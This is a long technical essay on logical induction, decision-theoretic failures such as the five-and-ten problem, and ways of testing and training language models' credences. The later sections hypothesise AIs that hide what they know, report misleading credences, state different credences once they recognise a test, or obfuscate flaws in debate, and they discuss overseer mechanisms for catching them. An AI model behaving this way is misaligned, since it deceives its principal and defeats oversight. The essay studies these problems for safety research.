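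The logical induction criterion does not rule this out, even though it is easy to prove that whoever takes 10 dollars gets 10 dollars. The sentence "the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing" can be refuted every day, so its price has to approach 0. But the agent never takes the 10, so the price of "the agent takes the 10" also approaches 0. If both prices are a hundredth of a cent, each is almost exactly right, but the agent's credence that it would get nothing, given that it takes the 10, is the ratio of the two prices, which is 1.

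A logical inductor can stay in this state permanently. Suppose that in an algorithm like LIA, one trader starts with most of the money and spends it on conditional bets that make the agent expect 5 dollars if it takes the 5 and nothing if it takes the 10. The agent takes the 5, so the bets about the 5 are accurate and the bets about the 10 are called off. The trader loses nothing and does the same the next day. The other traders don't have enough money to move the prices, and they can't earn any by betting against them. If the agent is choosing for a principal, she gets 5 dollars a day less than she could have, forever, even though the agent picks what it expects to be best and no efficient trader exploits it.

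Making the prices consistent with everything the deductive process has already proved fixes this exact case, because the agent then knows that taking the 10 yields 10. But this works only if someone can prove what an action would lead to before the agent decides, and nobody can prove how the principal will react to a phone call.

An agent can even take the worse option because of something it has proved. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs of what each choice would yield, takes the 5 if it finds a proof that the 5 is better, and otherwise takes the 10. Let P be the claim "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". If P is provable and the agent searches long enough, it finds the proof and takes the 5. Both halves of P are then true, the second because an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent's axioms can prove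 all this, so they prove that if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, they also prove P, so the agent takes the 5.

A little uncertainty about one's own actions isn't enough to prevent such mistakes. In another example, an agent almost always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It reasons that if it went right, it would be insane, which would have all sorts of bad consequences, so it goes left. People seem to avoid this mistake somehow. If you asked someone what would happen if they took the 5, they might say they would have to be blind, but they would still take the 10.

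The problem also arises outside logical uncertainty. AIXI is an idealised agent that starts with some credence in every computable environment and maximises expected reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs starting credences that give great weight to a "hell" hypothesis, on which any departure from some chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. As long as AIXI follows the policy, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the others, so AIXI's credence in it never falls. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that such an AIXI, faced with a row of slot machines, can get stuck playing any machine whose average payout is above zero.

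AIXI is modelled as separate from its environment and doesn't predict its own actions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a version that predicts its actions and observations as one sequence, and place it in an environment that repeats its last action back to it. For some sequences of actions, the agent's confidence that the next observation will match its last action never converges to 1. An adversary would have to choose those actions, though, and it isn't known whether the agent would ever choose them itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) proves that an idealised predictor can have hypotheses that include universes containing agents that use that same predictor. This helps with self-reference, but observation still can't decide between hypotheses that differ only about actions the agent never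 takes.

### Forced exploration

The standard remedy is epsilon-exploration, in which the agent takes each action with at least some small probability. In the five-and-ten problem, the rule could be "if your credence that you will take the 10 is below 1 percent, take it". Bets about the 10 then sometimes count, the rich trader loses money on them, and the agent eventually takes the 10 on about 99 percent of days. Taking the 5 on the other 1 percent costs the principal an average of 5 cents a day.

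Economists met the same problem in decision markets, where a principal asks forecasters how well each action would turn out and then acts on the answers. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that if she always takes the action with the best forecast, honesty isn't always a forecaster's best strategy. A forecaster who knows a lot about one action might give falsely low forecasts for the others so that she takes that one and his forecast of it is scored. Honesty is the best strategy if she might take any of the actions. But she must then sometimes take an action that she expects to be worse, and *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that making the chances of this small exposes her to large worst-case losses. That paper instead proposes asking for forecasts of an observable proxy for each action's consequences. For example,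 an AI could run a patch on a copy of the system, and the result would be a good proxy to the extent that the copy resembles the original.

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from exploration. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying to be a security guard, with an interviewer who can read character extremely well. If the applicant steals something at random, as an experiment, the theft may go unpunished because nobody could have predicted it. But an applicant who learned from this that stealing is profitable, and made a habit of it, wouldn't get the job.

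We can often do without exploration because the world is regular enough for us to predict what untried actions would do. A reader's comment on *What would I do?*, an online essay about agents that predict themselves, makes this point with an example. It is logically possible that the universe would reward you for diving into a sewer, but most of us are content never to find out. But the logical induction criterion doesn't require an agent to make sensible predictions about actions it never takes, because a trader earns nothing from such predictions.

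### When one trial is too many

If an AI has a one in a thousand chance of erasing its principal's backups at each decision, the chance that it erases them is 63 percent within 1,000 decisions and 99 percent within 5,000. Lowering the probability over time helps only if it falls so fast that the AI eventually stops exploring, and then a wrong expectation can survive.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a general result of this kind. They consider agents that are guaranteed to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. One such agent uses Thompson sampling. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its credences, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Unless the real environment offers nearly perfect rewards forever, any agent with this guarantee is certain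 either to destroy itself or to lose the ability to do so, which for a capable agent means losing many other abilities too. The guarantee still holds because "optimal" means optimal from the agent's current situation, so an agent in a trap satisfies it by doing as well as is possible in that trap.

No exploration strategy avoids this. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which one of two actions leads to high reward forever (Heaven), the other leads to low reward forever (Hell), and nothing indicates which is which. An agent that takes the first action with probability q reaches Heaven with probability q in one version of the problem and 1 − q in the other, so its chance of reaching Heaven can't exceed one half in both.

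Their solution is a mentor who can show the agent what to do in an unfamiliar situation. Under some standard assumptions, if the agent can apply what it learns to similar situations, its average shortfall compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both go to zero. The similarity assumption matters because, as *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) shows, without restrictions on the mentor's policy an agent either keeps asking forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

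If an AI has a principal, she is the obvious mentor, and Kosoy's restricted prior relies on the same idea. But asking her is itself an action. An AI that expects a phone call to enrage her will never ask, for the same reason that it never phones. So its designers have to impose a rule that it must ask in unfamiliar situations, and that rule has to override the AI's own expectations.

### What she would want on reflection

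Even an AI that tried every action would have to judge the results by what its principal wants. Suppose it must decide what to do with her diaries. Let V be the claim "on full reflection, she would want them published". Publishing has utility 1 if V is true and 0 if it is false, and locking the diaries away has utility 0.6 either way.

If the deductive process never proves or refutes V, the AI's limiting credence in V only has to be consistent with its other credences and lie strictly between 0 and 1. One AI's credence might settle at 0.9, leading it to publish the diaries, while another's settles at 0.1, leading it to lock them away. Both meet the criterion and maximise expected utility, so both are trying honestly, and further thinking need not ever make them agree.

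Evidence about her may not settle the matter either, just as purchases alone couldn't show whether someone who always buys oranges likes them. If she says she wants the diaries published, the second AI can still think that she is speaking out of vanity and that she would change her mind after more thought.

One could replace V with something observable, such as "she says yes after thinking about it for a week". The bets are settled if she takes the week and, like the bets about the phone call, called off if she never does. Nobody will ever run a thousand-year reflection, but a shorter process has its own risk, because an AI that spends the week with her can influence her final answer.

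### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) start from choices instead of credences. They considered having an agent maximise expected utility with a logical inductor's probabilities. As Garrabrant had pointed out, this fails because the agent never sees the outcomes of actions it doesn't take, so its expectations about them are never tested. Random exploration would fix this, but they don't think a theory of rationality should require an agent to randomise.

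In this setting, an agent faces a finite set of options every day, picks one, announces an estimate of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't define the rewards the other options would have given. A *hypothesis* is a rule that recommends an option each day and promises a reward for taking it. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions.

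The first is that it doesn't overestimate. If e_t is its estimate on day t and r_t is the reward it receives, then the average of e_t − r_t must have a limit of at most 0, or at least never stay above 0 by any fixed amount.

The second, *coverage*, concerns each hypothesis in some class, such as all those that a program can compute within a given time. A hypothesis outpromises the agent on a day when its promise h_t is higher than the agent's estimate. If this happens only finitely often, the agent owes the hypothesis nothing. If it happens infinitely often, the agent must have tested the hypothesis by taking the option it recommended, on infinitely many days, and the hypothesis must have a bad record:

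the sum, over the test days so far, of r_t − h_t

must go to minus infinity along the days on which the agent rejects the hypothesis. In other words, an agent may ignore a tempting offer only if such offers keep falling short when it accepts them.

This solves the five-and-ten problem. Suppose taking the 5 gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the 10 gives a reward of 1. An agent that always takes the 5 can't estimate more than 0.5 without overestimating, so the hypothesis "take the 10, and get 1" predicts a higher reward than the agent's estimate every day. The agent therefore has to test the hypothesis. Every test gives a reward of 1, so the hypothesis's record of actual minus predicted reward stays at 0, and the agent can reject it on only finitely many days. After that, the agent's estimate is 1, and since it mustn't overestimate, it has to take the 10 on all but a vanishing share of days.

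An agent needs the promises because comparing average rewards can mislead it. Suppose it compared the averages of two policies, one that always takes the best option and one that often takes a worse one. If it tested the first on days when every option was poor and the second on days when the options were good, the worse policy would look better. A hypothesis that has to promise a reward in advance can promise little on poor days, so the agent can judge it fairly.

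Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder chooses the option, pays its bid, and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a daily allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) dollars on day n for hypothesis number i. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, so even one that has lost everything can eventually afford another test. But the total paid out per day goes to zero. Over the first 1,000 days, the allowances for all hypotheses add up to about 12 dollars, so the agent's average overestimate is at most about 1.2 cents per day.

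The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Except in trivial cases, it does need more, because otherwise a hypothesis could predict the agent's choice, recommend a different one, and promise a reward of 1 without ever being tested.

### Lotteries, traps and games

The theory gives sensible answers about remote digits of pi. Suppose that on day t the agent can take either a fixed reward x_t or a reward equal to the 2^t-th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. The hypothesis "take x_t, and get x_t" is always correct. The hypothesis "take the digit, and get 0.49" yields more than it promises on average, provided that the agent can't tell in advance which digits are 1. The same is true for any other promise below 0.5. So in the limit the agent's estimate must be at least the larger of x_t and 0.5. To earn that much, the agent has to take the digit when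 x_t is below 0.5 and the fixed reward when x_t is above 0.5, on all but a vanishing share of days.

The general theorem is that if one of the options is always a lottery with an efficiently computable average, the agent earns at least that average in the long run. This holds with probability 1 for lotteries that are truly random, and it also holds for sequences that only look random to anyone with the agent's computing power. The agent also earns at least as much as any option guarantees, if an efficient program can identify the option and the guaranteed amount.

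The last result covers an offer designed to defeat the agent. One option gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. Whichever option the agent takes, the other seems better in hindsight. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5. A standard that minimised regret would have to count the reward of 1 as missed, although no agent could have received it by taking the second option.

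Two such agents can also play a game against each other. Suppose each gets 0.7 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 0.3. By the folk theorem of Oesterheld and colleagues, the agents can converge to a pattern of play arbitrarily close to any that gives each of them more than it can guarantee for itself, so they can cooperate nearly all the time. The hypothesis "defect, and get 1" outpromises both agents, but if each agent tests it only on days when the other defects too, the agent gets only 0.3 and the hypothesis's record keeps getting worse. This cooperation doesn't rely on threats about the future, because the agents care only about the current day's reward. But the theorem also allows patterns that give each agent barely more than 0.3, so two AIs that serve different principals could both meet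 the standard and still do badly for them.

### What the tests cost

One could define an AI as honestly trying if it is a boundedly rational inductive agent whose reward is its principal's utility. This definition would catch the AI that never phones, which the logical induction criterion misses, and it wouldn't require anyone to say what would have happened if the AI had acted differently.

The AI tests a hypothesis by acting on it, so a test can do real harm. Consider the hypothesis "move her savings into an account that only you control, and get 1". If the AI's usual estimate is 0.7, this hypothesis promises more every day, and the AI has to try it infinitely often. It can space the tests out so that the average reward lost to them goes to zero, but she may lose everything in the first one. Because the reward can't fall below 0, her ruin counts as one bad day. On later days the AI has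 to do only as well as it can for someone with no savings. Cohen and colleagues found the same leniency in asymptotic optimality. Like a trader in LIA, a hypothesis could save up its winnings and spend them on the one day when a single choice matters.

If her designers know which options are dangerous, they could remove them from the set the AI chooses from. They could also count her veto as a failed test, so that the AI could reject a plan without carrying it out. The AI would then have to forgo any good plan that she wrongly vetoed, which seems acceptable when the alternative is trying every plan that looks promising enough.

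Learning is also slow. Suppose the hypothesis "take the 5, and get 0.5" is first on the list and "take the 10, and get 1" is third. With the allowances above, the third can outbid the first after about 50 days. If "take the 10, and get 1" is tenth instead, and nothing else on the list recommends the 10, it needs about 3 × 10^21 days. Other allowances would make learning faster, but the guarantees would still apply only in the limit.

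The theory constrains only the AI's estimate of its own reward, so an AI could meet its requirements while telling its principal anything about her patches. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger version could imply the kind of coherence that logical inductors have, and they conjecture that logical inductors with pseudorandom exploration could be used to build their agents. For now, a definition of honest trying would need the logical induction criterion for what the AI believes and reports, and something like coverage for what it does.

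Neither condition helps with the diaries. A boundedly rational inductive agent needs a reward every day, so someone has to score the decision to publish soon after the AI makes it. If the principal gives the score, the AI learns to do what she approves of at the time, which leaves unsettled whether she would still approve on full reflection.

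## Testing the credences of present AI systems

A logical inductor publishes a price for each sentence, which gives traders a definite number to bet against. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and doesn't list its credences, so anyone who wants to bet against them must first decide what they are. One can ask the model for a number, calculate one from its token probabilities or its internal activity, or infer one from its choices.

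The simplest way to find a model's credence in an event is to ask for it, but the answer may depend on the wording. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) therefore includes a test that compares a model's answers when the same event is described in different ways. If the number changes with the description, the model has no single credence in the event to which the laws of probability could apply.

Token probabilities look more direct. For a yes-or-no question, one can compare the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next token. Dragonevskiy did this with several small models but had to discard the first run because one answer option was a Cyrillic letter that matched the first token of the Russian word for "true", which inverted the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reviews earlier research that found token probabilities often differ from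 the confidence a model states.

For longer answers, one must also choose which tokens to count. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) studies this choice for mathematical questions. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) found that the average probability of the answer's tokens is a poor measure of confidence that the answer is right, because a model has usually settled on its answer while reasoning. It then assigns those tokens high probability even if the answer is wrong.

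In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a forecasting model's internal activity whether its forecast would turn out right. The probes were much better calibrated than the model's stated confidence, so the model contained information that its stated confidence left out. But the model may not have used that information, since the probes learned which internal patterns go with correct forecasts by being trained on the outcomes.

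An AI's choices are the most relevant evidence of whether it is honestly trying, because the definition concerns the expectations it acts on. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan (2025) let models decide whether to take on tasks when failure was costly. All the models were overconfident, but their decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates of their chances of success. They resembled the AI that deploys every patch because its credence is 0.95, rather than the one that deploys despite a credence of 0.7.

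### All reasonable ascriptions at once

Christiano proposed a way to avoid choosing between these methods in *Towards formalizing universality*, which considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to a computation and asks whether an overseer is better informed than the computation under all of them. One way is to take the computation's answers at face value. Another is to assume, for example, that a chess program is trying to win, and infer what it must believe about the position. A third is to ask how a computation's behaviour depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 had that number been composite, one can say it knows that the number is prime.

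"Better informed" can't mean more accurate about everything, since even someone who learns a true fact will change some credences in the wrong direction. Christiano therefore defines it from the standpoint of a third party, such as ourselves. Let E be our own expectations, E_1 the overseer's and E_2 those we ascribe to the computation. Then E_1 *dominates* E_2 if

E[X, given Φ(E_1, E_2)] = E[E_1[X], given Φ(E_1, E_2)]

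for every bounded quantity X and every suitable property Φ of the two sets of expectations. Suppose X is 1 if a patch is correct and 0 if it isn't, and we learn that the overseer's expectation is about 0.3 and the AI's is about 0.9. Under dominance, our own expectation should then be about 0.3. If we would move to 0.5, we think the AI knows something that the overseer has missed.

The formula resembles the logical inductor's trust in its later credences and needs a similar precaution. Φ has to be simple and can't depend on infinitely precise values. X might itself be about E_1 or E_2, so without these restrictions, paradoxes like the sentence about its own price would return.

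No fixed overseer can dominate every computation, so Christiano allows the overseer to be slightly more powerful than the computation it examines and to use that computation as a hint. A family of overseers is *ascription universal* if each overseer's stated beliefs dominate the beliefs that any reasonable procedure ascribes to the computation it examines. Such an overseer would catch the AI that secretly works out which patches are faulty but reports 0.7 for all of them. Some part of the AI's internal activity depends on which patches are faulty, so a reasonable procedure would ascribe that knowledge to it, and the overseer would have to know which patches are faulty too.

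A commenter objected that this is "prescribing beliefs" and not ascribing them. The same outputs fit many combinations of beliefs and irrational habits, so whoever interprets them decides what the agent believes. Another commenter asked whether a program that converts image files has a belief about which format is better, and Christiano's answer applies here too. He does not assume there is a fact about what a system believes. We can ascribe any belief to the converter without making the overseer's task harder, because we have no reason to trust an arbitrary belief over the overseer. The hard cases are systems that do substantial computation to make their beliefs accurate.

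This seems a good answer to the objection, but it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". A procedure that factored a huge number itself and then attributed knowledge of the factors to a pocket calculator would make the overseer's task impossible. Christiano wants to exclude procedures that do the hard work themselves, and he calls this the biggest source of informality in the definition. He also thought none of the overseers he suggested, such as a debate with a human judge, would plausibly be universal without further mechanisms.

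Dragonevskiy starts from inferential-role semantics, a theory in the philosophy of language on which the meaning of an expression consists in the inferences it permits. He measures how well a model understands a word by the guaranteed profit a trader can make by combining bets on a few related claims at the model's credences. A smaller profit indicates better understanding. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B understood "capital of" almost perfectly, but for claims about which of two mountains is higher, the median guaranteed profit was 43 cents per dollar staked. Although the model will always give a number, it is doubtful whether it has credences about mountain heights at all.

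### Looking for a sure profit

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used betting to grade forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. They asked models separately about logically related events and calculated how much a bettor could be sure of making. The bettor trades with a market maker that starts from the model's probabilities and pays according to the logarithm of each price change. If the model gives p to an event and q to its negation, the guaranteed profit in dollars is

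−2 × log( √(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q) ).

For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6 this is about 1 cent, which they took as the threshold for failing. For p = 0.89 and q = 0.01 it is nearly 6 cents. Both sums are off from 1 by 0.1, but the logarithm penalizes errors near certainty more heavily.

They applied ten such checks to models from 2024, using questions from prediction markets and news articles. One check was whether the credence in P times the credence in Q given P equals the credence in both. On the market questions, models that did badly on this check also tended to forecast badly, with a correlation of 0.92. For the simpler check on negations, the correlation was 0.60 on the market questions and −0.36 on the news questions. With all ten checks combined, it was 0.62 on the market questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Scores on a standard test of general knowledge predicted forecasting performance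 almost as well, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.38, so the correlation between consistency and forecasting may be partly due to more capable models being better at both.

Paleka and colleagues built a system that generated related questions, worked out the bets that would exploit a model's answers, and adjusted the model's forecasts to remove the profit. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used to correct them, but not reliably on others, and were no more accurate overall. Even a forecaster that gives every event a 50 percent chance passes the checks on negations and paraphrases perfectly, so passing them does not require accuracy.

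In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) replaced the separate checks with a search for the best possible set of bets. The bets were on a stock's next-day return, which could fall into any of four ranges. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible, and they asked about each event in a separate session.

The score is the largest gain a bettor can guarantee by trading at most one share in total at the model's credences. In one case, a model gave credences of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges, but 0.8167 to the two combined. A bettor who buys a third of a share in each range and sells a third of a share in the combination gains just over 1 cent whatever happens.

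The score can also be defined without bets, as the smallest amount such that changing each forecast by no more than that amount could make them all coherent. Across the 15 models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score ranged from 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, therefore did better than the much stronger models released since. The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence, though the two rankings broadly agreed.

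GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer 95 percent of the time when asked again, so its incoherence was mostly not random noise. Irrelevant remarks, such as a mention that the asker's phone battery was at 70 percent, increased its incoherence, sometimes tenfold. But the incoherence almost vanished when all 14 questions appeared in one query. The model could evidently produce coherent credences when the query showed which claims had to fit together.

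Dragonevskiy gives a possible reason why context matters so much. Suppose half of a model's training text comes from an author who asserts a claim and half from one who denies it. Each author uses their own recognisable style 70 percent of the time and the other's style the rest of the time. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 after a question in the first author's style and 0.3 after one in the second's. A trader can buy at 30 cents, sell at 70, and keep 40 cents whether or not the claim is true. A larger model or more text wouldn't remove the profit, because the training never compares the two contexts. The model is right to treat style as evidence of who wrote the text, but the style of a user's question isn't evidence about the claim.

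These tests are stricter than the logical induction criterion in one respect, because a sure profit on a single day counts against the model. They avoid requiring logical omniscience only because the examiner picks events whose logical relations are easy to work out. The tests are also much weaker than the criterion, because no bettor in them learns from outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent is perfectly coherent.

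### Forecasts of their own success

An AI's expectations about its own abilities affect nearly everything it does for its principal, and outcomes usually show quickly whether those expectations were right. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open problems in geometric analysis, which combines geometry with differential equations. In August 2026 the model listed 100 conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50 percent chance of settling and gave a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 that were already settled or had no clear formulation matching the original problem.

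The model's stated probability of success on the other 87 averaged 0.617, but it settled only nine (10.3 percent), with proofs checked in Lean. A trader that sold a one-dollar share in each success, priced at the model's stated probability, would have received $53.67 and paid out $9, a gain of 51 cents a share. Forecasting 50 percent every time would have given a lower squared error.

The stated probabilities still contained information. When a conjecture that the model settled was compared with one that it didn't, the settled one had the higher probability about 71 percent of the time. Dividing every probability by six would have removed almost all of the average error, so the model was much better at ranking problems than at assigning them probabilities. If it kept making such forecasts and seeing the results, an extremely simple trader could exploit it.

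The model chose the problems itself, which probably made the result look worse. Anyone who estimates a thousand chances with some error and keeps only the high estimates will keep many overestimates. But such selection can't explain a persistent bias in a logical inductor, because the theorem on recurring unbiasedness covers selections that depend on the agent's own prices. Some of the conjectures also had similar proofs, so the 87 results weren't independent.

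*Blind Spots* (2026) found overconfidence on more ordinary work. Models read descriptions of command-line tasks and estimated their chances of success before starting. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41. All the models lowered their estimates for the harder tasks, but not by enough.

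Doing the work doesn't seem to be enough to correct this overconfidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model that had finished its tasks estimated its success rate at 77 percent, when the actual rate was 22 percent. Barkan found that several models became more overconfident as they worked through a multi-step task. After seeing examples of their own failures, some models lowered their estimates and made much better decisions, while others did not. This difference matters for the logical induction criterion, which allows a bad first estimate but not a permanent failure to learn from results.

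### Rewarding calibrated answers

Ordinary training can encourage overconfidence. Developers often train a model to reason by rewarding it with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess earns as much as a sound answer. Damani and colleagues had the model state a credence q in its own answer and changed the reward to

R = c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the answer's chance of being correct is p, the expected reward works out to p² − (q − p)². The second term is smallest when q = p, so the model does best to state its true chance of success. The first term then rewards it for choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

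A scoring rule is *proper* if honest forecasts get the best expected score, but not every proper rule works here. Suppose the penalty were logarithmic and the model's best answer had a 50 percent chance of being correct. Submitting that answer with a credence of 0.5 would give an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model could do better by submitting a deliberately wrong answer with a credence of 0, which would give a reward of 0.

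On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the average gap between stated credence and accuracy was 0.03 with the method and 0.37 with ordinary training. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62 percent with the method and 63 percent with ordinary training. On other kinds of questions, the gap was 0.21 with the method and 0.46 with ordinary training. Damani and colleagues ran these experiments in 2025 on a model with 7 billion parameters, so the results are evidence about the method, not about today's leading systems.

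Training a model with a proper score corrects some of the errors that traders would exploit. If the model states a credence of 0.9 for each answer in a group, but only 60 percent are correct, lowering its credence to 0.6 would raise its average reward on that group by 0.3² = 0.09. A fully trained model would therefore have no such error in any group it could learn to recognise. But training stops before that point and covers only the kinds of questions the developers chose, while a trader in the criterion keeps searching for new groups forever.

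Dragonevskiy trained a small model against a trader that bet on negations and on differences between question formats. The trader's guaranteed profit on negations almost disappeared, but the model became useless in two of the four runs. In those runs it learned either to give everything about 50 percent or to hold extreme credences that were consistent with each other but had little to do with the truth. Adding a squared-error penalty on claims with known answers prevented this in at least eight of ten runs. The penalty alone did not reduce the differences between formats, so the training needed both the trader and the penalty. The logical induction criterion needs no separate penalty, because its traders include those who bet on outcomes as well as those who exploit contradictions.

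### Probabilities that an opponent can't fault

Both training methods need claims that someone can check. Debate is a proposed method for claims too complicated to check directly. Two AIs argue, and a human judges one small part of the dispute. For example, an AI that says a long patch is correct would break its claim into smaller ones, and its opponent would challenge one of them. They would repeat this until they reached a line that a person could check.

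A dishonest debater can defeat this by hiding the flaw. Suppose it claims that a large number is prime and backs this up with ten claims, each saying that a different range of smaller numbers contains no factor. A quick test may show that the number isn't prime without revealing a factor. The honest opponent then knows that at least one of the ten claims is false but has to guess which, because no known method finds the factors of such numbers efficiently. The dishonest debater can then split the chosen range again.

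*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol in which one AI, the prover, breaks a claim into parts and another, the estimator, gives a probability for each part. The prover must then say whether the estimator's probability for the claim was too high or too low. If it gets the direction right, it earns a reward proportional to the error. The prover also chooses which part to examine next, and human judgement settles the last round.

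Suppose the estimator gave a patch a 0.9 chance of being correct, but its probabilities for the parts imply only 0.6. The prover can say that 0.9 was too high and expect to gain 0.3 times that round's stake, just as a trader gains 30 cents by selling something at 90 cents and buying it back at 60. In the prime number example, if exactly one range contains a factor and nobody can tell which, the estimator can give each range a 10 percent chance. The prover can't find a profitable objection to this, and similarly no efficient trader could find a profitable bet against a 10 percent credence that a remote digit of pi is a 7.

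The main theorem is that for any prover there is an estimator whose probabilities the prover can't, on average, tell from the truth. The estimator needs somewhat more computation than the prover, and how much more depends heavily on how many parts a claim has. The bound on the estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is 64 for two parts and more than a billion for ten.

An honest prover needs arguments that aren't too sensitive to errors in their parts. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each part has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that its conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. A chain of ten steps that must all be correct has ρ = 10. With d levels of splitting below the original claim, the theorem guarantees the honest prover an expected reward of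 only 1/ρ^(d+1). For d = 3, this is 1/256 for the claim about studies and 1/10,000 for the chain. If every argument the prover can find is unstable, it may lose even when it is right. The revised paper of July 2026 corrects an error in the definition of stability used in the first version of the theorem.

The estimator plays much the same role as LIA, and the prover much the same role as a trader. Both the estimator and LIA need more computing power than their opponents, and neither is faulted for errors its opponents can't detect. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues build the estimator for one particular prover, by having it play that prover repeatedly and correct its errors, whereas LIA has to produce one set of prices that no efficient trader can exploit. The debate has a fixed length, and its guarantee doesn't depend on reaching a limit. The guarantee is an average over questions, however,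 so the debate could still miss the one patch that erases the backups.

### Credences outside the test

Suppose an AI gives every patch it writes in testing a 0.7 chance of being correct, and 70 percent of them are. This is good evidence that it can tell how reliable its patches are, but weaker evidence that it is honestly trying, because it might recognise the tests and state 0.95 when its principal asks whether to deploy. The traders in the logical induction criterion don't have this problem, since they bet on the same prices that guide the AI's actions.

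An examiner could come closer to this by recording the credences the AI gives during real work and settling the bets later. The examiner could also ask about the same patch in a setting that looks like a test and in one that doesn't. If the answers are 0.7 and 0.95, a trader can make a sure profit of 25 cents. But the difference needn't be deliberate, because a remark about a phone battery can change a model's forecasts. And if the AI recognises both settings as tests, the examiner will find no difference.

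An AI may also state one credence and act on another, which an examiner can check by varying the principal's stakes. Suppose an AI states a credence of 0.7 that a patch is correct, but still deploys it when a fault would harm the principal eight times as much as a correct patch would benefit her. Then either the AI is acting on a credence of at least about 0.89, or it cares less about her losses than she does. Barkan's finding that models' decisions matched their estimates is encouraging, but the models in those experiments had no evident reason to hide anything.

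Varying the stakes would not expose the AI that knows which patches are faulty but reports 0.7 for all of them and always acts as if it knew no more. Finding its hidden credences requires some access to its internals. Sarfati and colleagues took a step towards this with their probes, which they tested by removing news articles from a forecasting model's instructions. In 23 percent of the cases where an article had a large influence, removing it changed the forecast but not the model's written reasoning. The probes tracked these changes much better than the reasoning did and predicted their direction in 84 percent of cases. However, training the probes required thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, and the model wasn't trying to conceal anything.
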